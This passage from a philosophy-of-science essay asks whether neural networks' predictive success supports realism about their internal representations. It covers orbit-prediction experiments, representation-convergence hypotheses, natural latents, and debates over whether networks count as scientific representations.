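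Van Fraassen suggested that the success of surviving theories needs no explanation beyond selection, because unsuccessful theories die out. Jarrett Leplin replied that strict qualifying rules explain why all the finalists at Wimbledon are good at tennis, but not why these particular players are good. Similarly, training explains how engineers came to have a network that predicts well, but not what about this network makes its predictions good. Leplin is right that this still needs explaining, but the explanation might be a large stock of rules of thumb that work on cases like those in the training data.

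### Orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can investigate how a false picture succeeds if they train a network on data whose laws they already know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

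Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network would use Newtonian ideas in a new task. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the network further to predict the strength of this force, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which made sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program searched for a formula matching the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

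A broader test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave different answers for solar systems in nearly the same state, and similar answers for systems in very different states. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of a single law.

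The network succeeded without the theory that a physicist would have hoped to find in it, but this does not show that its picture was false. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses without knowing about gravitational force, and planets do move very nearly in ellipses. The tests also measured what the network learned from further training, which is only indirect evidence of what it contained beforehand.

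Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same network and found that it had only a rough map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. A linear probe for a planet's position reached an *R*² of only about 0.86. The network may have stored position nonlinearly, but Liu and colleagues think the poor map explains why it never learned the force law.

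They then trained new networks on simpler simulations of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They gave the positions as ordinary numbers, added noise to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force with an *R*² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

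If one knows the force on a planet, its last two positions are enough to predict the next. For example, suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull gives it an acceleration of 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. If it is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199), repeating its last step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull changes this by 0.2² × (−1, 0), or (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. With 100 past positions, a network can predict the next one without using the force, by fitting an ellipse to them and continuing along it.

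The networks given more of the past as input made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by their success would therefore have meant choosing ellipses over forces. Liu and colleagues regard only the Newtonian network as having the beginnings of real understanding, and speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But for a single planet around a fixed sun, Newton's law implies that the orbit is an ellipse, so both pictures are true and neither success is a miracle. The no-miracles argument still faces a problem, because the prediction scores do not show which picture a network has, or whether it has either. The probes are better evidence, though they show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

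*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn 2026) offers a general explanation for results like those of Vafa and colleagues. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify those solutions. Freeborn still thinks networks often understand their subjects. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Networks fall short of the scientific ideal partly because they unify those regularities only weakly. On this view, a realist could believe that a successful network has found many local regularities without believing that it has found the law behind them.

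### When different networks agree

One successful network might have a false picture by accident, but a picture shared by many different networks would be harder to dismiss. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, whatever their design and whether they work with text or images. Networks can agree in this sense without having the same features, as long as they treat the same things as similar. For example, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text might both place dogs closer to wolves than to cars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain such agreement, because the networks would all be approaching the true structure behind the data.

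There are at least two other explanations, one of which is shared data. If engineers trained a hundred networks of different designs on positions calculated from Ptolemy's tables, the networks might well agree with one another, and their agreement would reveal something about the tables. Even photographs and text have a common source, because people produced both and chose subjects that interested them and that human eyes or instruments could detect. A network trained on photographs and another trained on text could therefore agree about the world as people record it, and both could leave out the same things.

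The other explanation for agreement between networks is that they were trained on the same task. Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network to continue games of Othello, in which two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares. Two different boards sometimes allow exactly the same legal moves. When the researchers trained the networks on new tasks, all five kinds were more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Some networks that learned to reconstruct the board got pieces wrong but still got the legal moves right. The five designs agreed because they had all learned to predict the next move, and the differences between such boards do not matter for that task.

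Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, generalise this explanation. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a kind of organism perceives it, which depends on what it can sense and what matters to it. They extend the idea to networks, whose data, design and training objective play a similar role. They argue that two systems agree to the extent that these constraints overlap, not because they are converging on a single best representation.

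If there is one best representation, differences between systems should be errors with no particular pattern, whereas if the Umwelt hypothesis is right, they should be systematic and often useful. Bosch and colleagues point out that bees see ultraviolet light but not red, that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and that many image networks recognise objects by texture where people rely more on shape. Better-performing networks also do not always resemble the human brain more closely.

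This evidence counts against the claim that all representations converge, but it is much weaker evidence against realism. A road map and a geological map of the same county differ systematically, and both can be accurate. A realist can say the same of the bee's view of a flower and ours. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can also reply that it concerns very capable systems with very varied data, and that bees are not such systems. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain even in those systems, but nobody has yet been able to test this prediction.

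Bosch and colleagues also don't rule out universal representations. They suggest that all animals may represent solid obstacles, which different animals can detect by sight, touch or echoes. This agreement probably reflects the world, since these senses receive very different signals and the obstacle is what the signals have in common. But the animals also share the task of not bumping into things, which could explain the agreement too. To distinguish these explanations for neural networks, researchers would have to vary the data and the task separately and see which agreements remain after both changes.

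### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to work out mathematically when two observers must agree. A latent is a hidden variable a model uses to explain its data. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once we know the latent, knowing one part of the data doesn't help us predict another. *Redundancy* means we can recover the latent from either part alone.

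Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and we divide 1,000 tosses into two halves. Either half is usually enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about four percentage points, and once we know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. The bias is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

In the exact case, there is a short proof that observers must agree. Suppose two observers assign the same probabilities to data with parts *X*₁ and *X*₂. One explains the data with a natural latent *A*, and the other with a natural latent *B*.

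1. By redundancy, *X*₁ alone determines *B*, and so does *X*₂ alone.
2. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *A*.
3. So, given *A*, the value of *B* calculated from *X*₁ is independent of the value calculated from *X*₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it cannot vary.
4. *A* therefore determines *B*. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, *B* determines *A*.

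Two networks that both found natural latents in the same data would therefore have variables we could translate into each other, even if their designs had nothing in common. But the theorem is about data, so if *X*₁ and *X*₂ came from Ptolemy's tables, the observers would agree about whatever lay behind the tables. Wentworth also holds that the physical world is full of such latents and that a wide range of minds will find them, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show how often real data meet the two conditions or whether training finds the latents when they do.

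The history of physics gives some reason for doubt. Philosophers once hoped to derive each successful theory from a deeper one, using extra laws to translate between their vocabularies. Even the standard examples do not quite work. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but Newton's theory implies that it decreases with height, by about 0.3 per cent at ten kilometres. Temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but to something different in radiation. "Mass" does not mean quite the same thing for Einstein as it did for Newton. If physicists have no single vocabulary that works at every scale, we should not assume that networks will converge on one. They may agree only about the world at the scale where people live and collect data.

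This is a good objection to the idea of a final representation that includes everything, but a weaker one to a modest realism. If we ignore air resistance, Galileo's law is accurate to within 0.3 per cent for anything dropped from less than ten kilometres, and Newton's theory explains why. A network that learned only Galileo's law would still have learned something true about falling bodies, even though it would be wrong about the Moon.

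### What scientists can do with an accurate network

Even a network with an accurate picture might not represent the world for the scientists who use it. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks, which have little theory about their subject built in, do not meet the usual conditions for scientific representation. A scientific representation lets people draw conclusions about something by reasoning about a model of it. For example, an astronomer can reason about a diagram of the solar system because she knows which dot stands for Jupiter.

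Some philosophers hold that a model represents its target only if it stands in a definite relation to it, such as similarity, and that users establish this relation by interpreting the model's parts. Kieval replies that users of a generic network normally read off the output without interpreting the network's parts. Other philosophers require only that people have justified practices for drawing conclusions from the model, but one detailed account of these practices still includes interpreting the model's elements in light of what scientists know about the target. Kieval worries that if we dropped that requirement, almost anything people use to draw conclusions would count as a representation, which would make the concept of representation trivial.

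Kieval thinks that probes and interventions are the wrong way to look for the missing interpretation, because they explain how the network works and do not necessarily give scientists a usable model of the phenomenon it models. The Alzheimer's study partly supports this. Goodfire's researchers drew a hypothesis about fragment length from the features of Pleiades, but they had to test it without the network. Still, they learned what to measure from those features, so interpreting a network can at least be a first step towards a model that scientists can reason with.

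Kieval's solution is to build theory into the network's design. For example, AlphaFold 2's design encourages its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. If the design fits what scientists know about the subject, they have some reason to think that the network's representations track real structure, even if they cannot say what each one means. The orbit networks that were given only two past positions are a similar case. Liu and colleagues chose that limit because Newton's law needs no more.

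But making that choice required knowing Newton's law. In a field where no such law is known, researchers wouldn't know which limit to impose, and if they went by prediction scores, they would choose the networks with the longer memory. Building in a theory also makes the network's success less useful as independent evidence for that theory, because the designers supplied part of the network's picture of the world themselves.

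None of this conflicts with realism about features, because the tests for whether an activation represents something concern what the network does with information, while Kieval's conditions concern what people can do with the network. The Mars network could have a working part that represents an epicycle even if the astronomer can use the network only to predict where Mars will appear.
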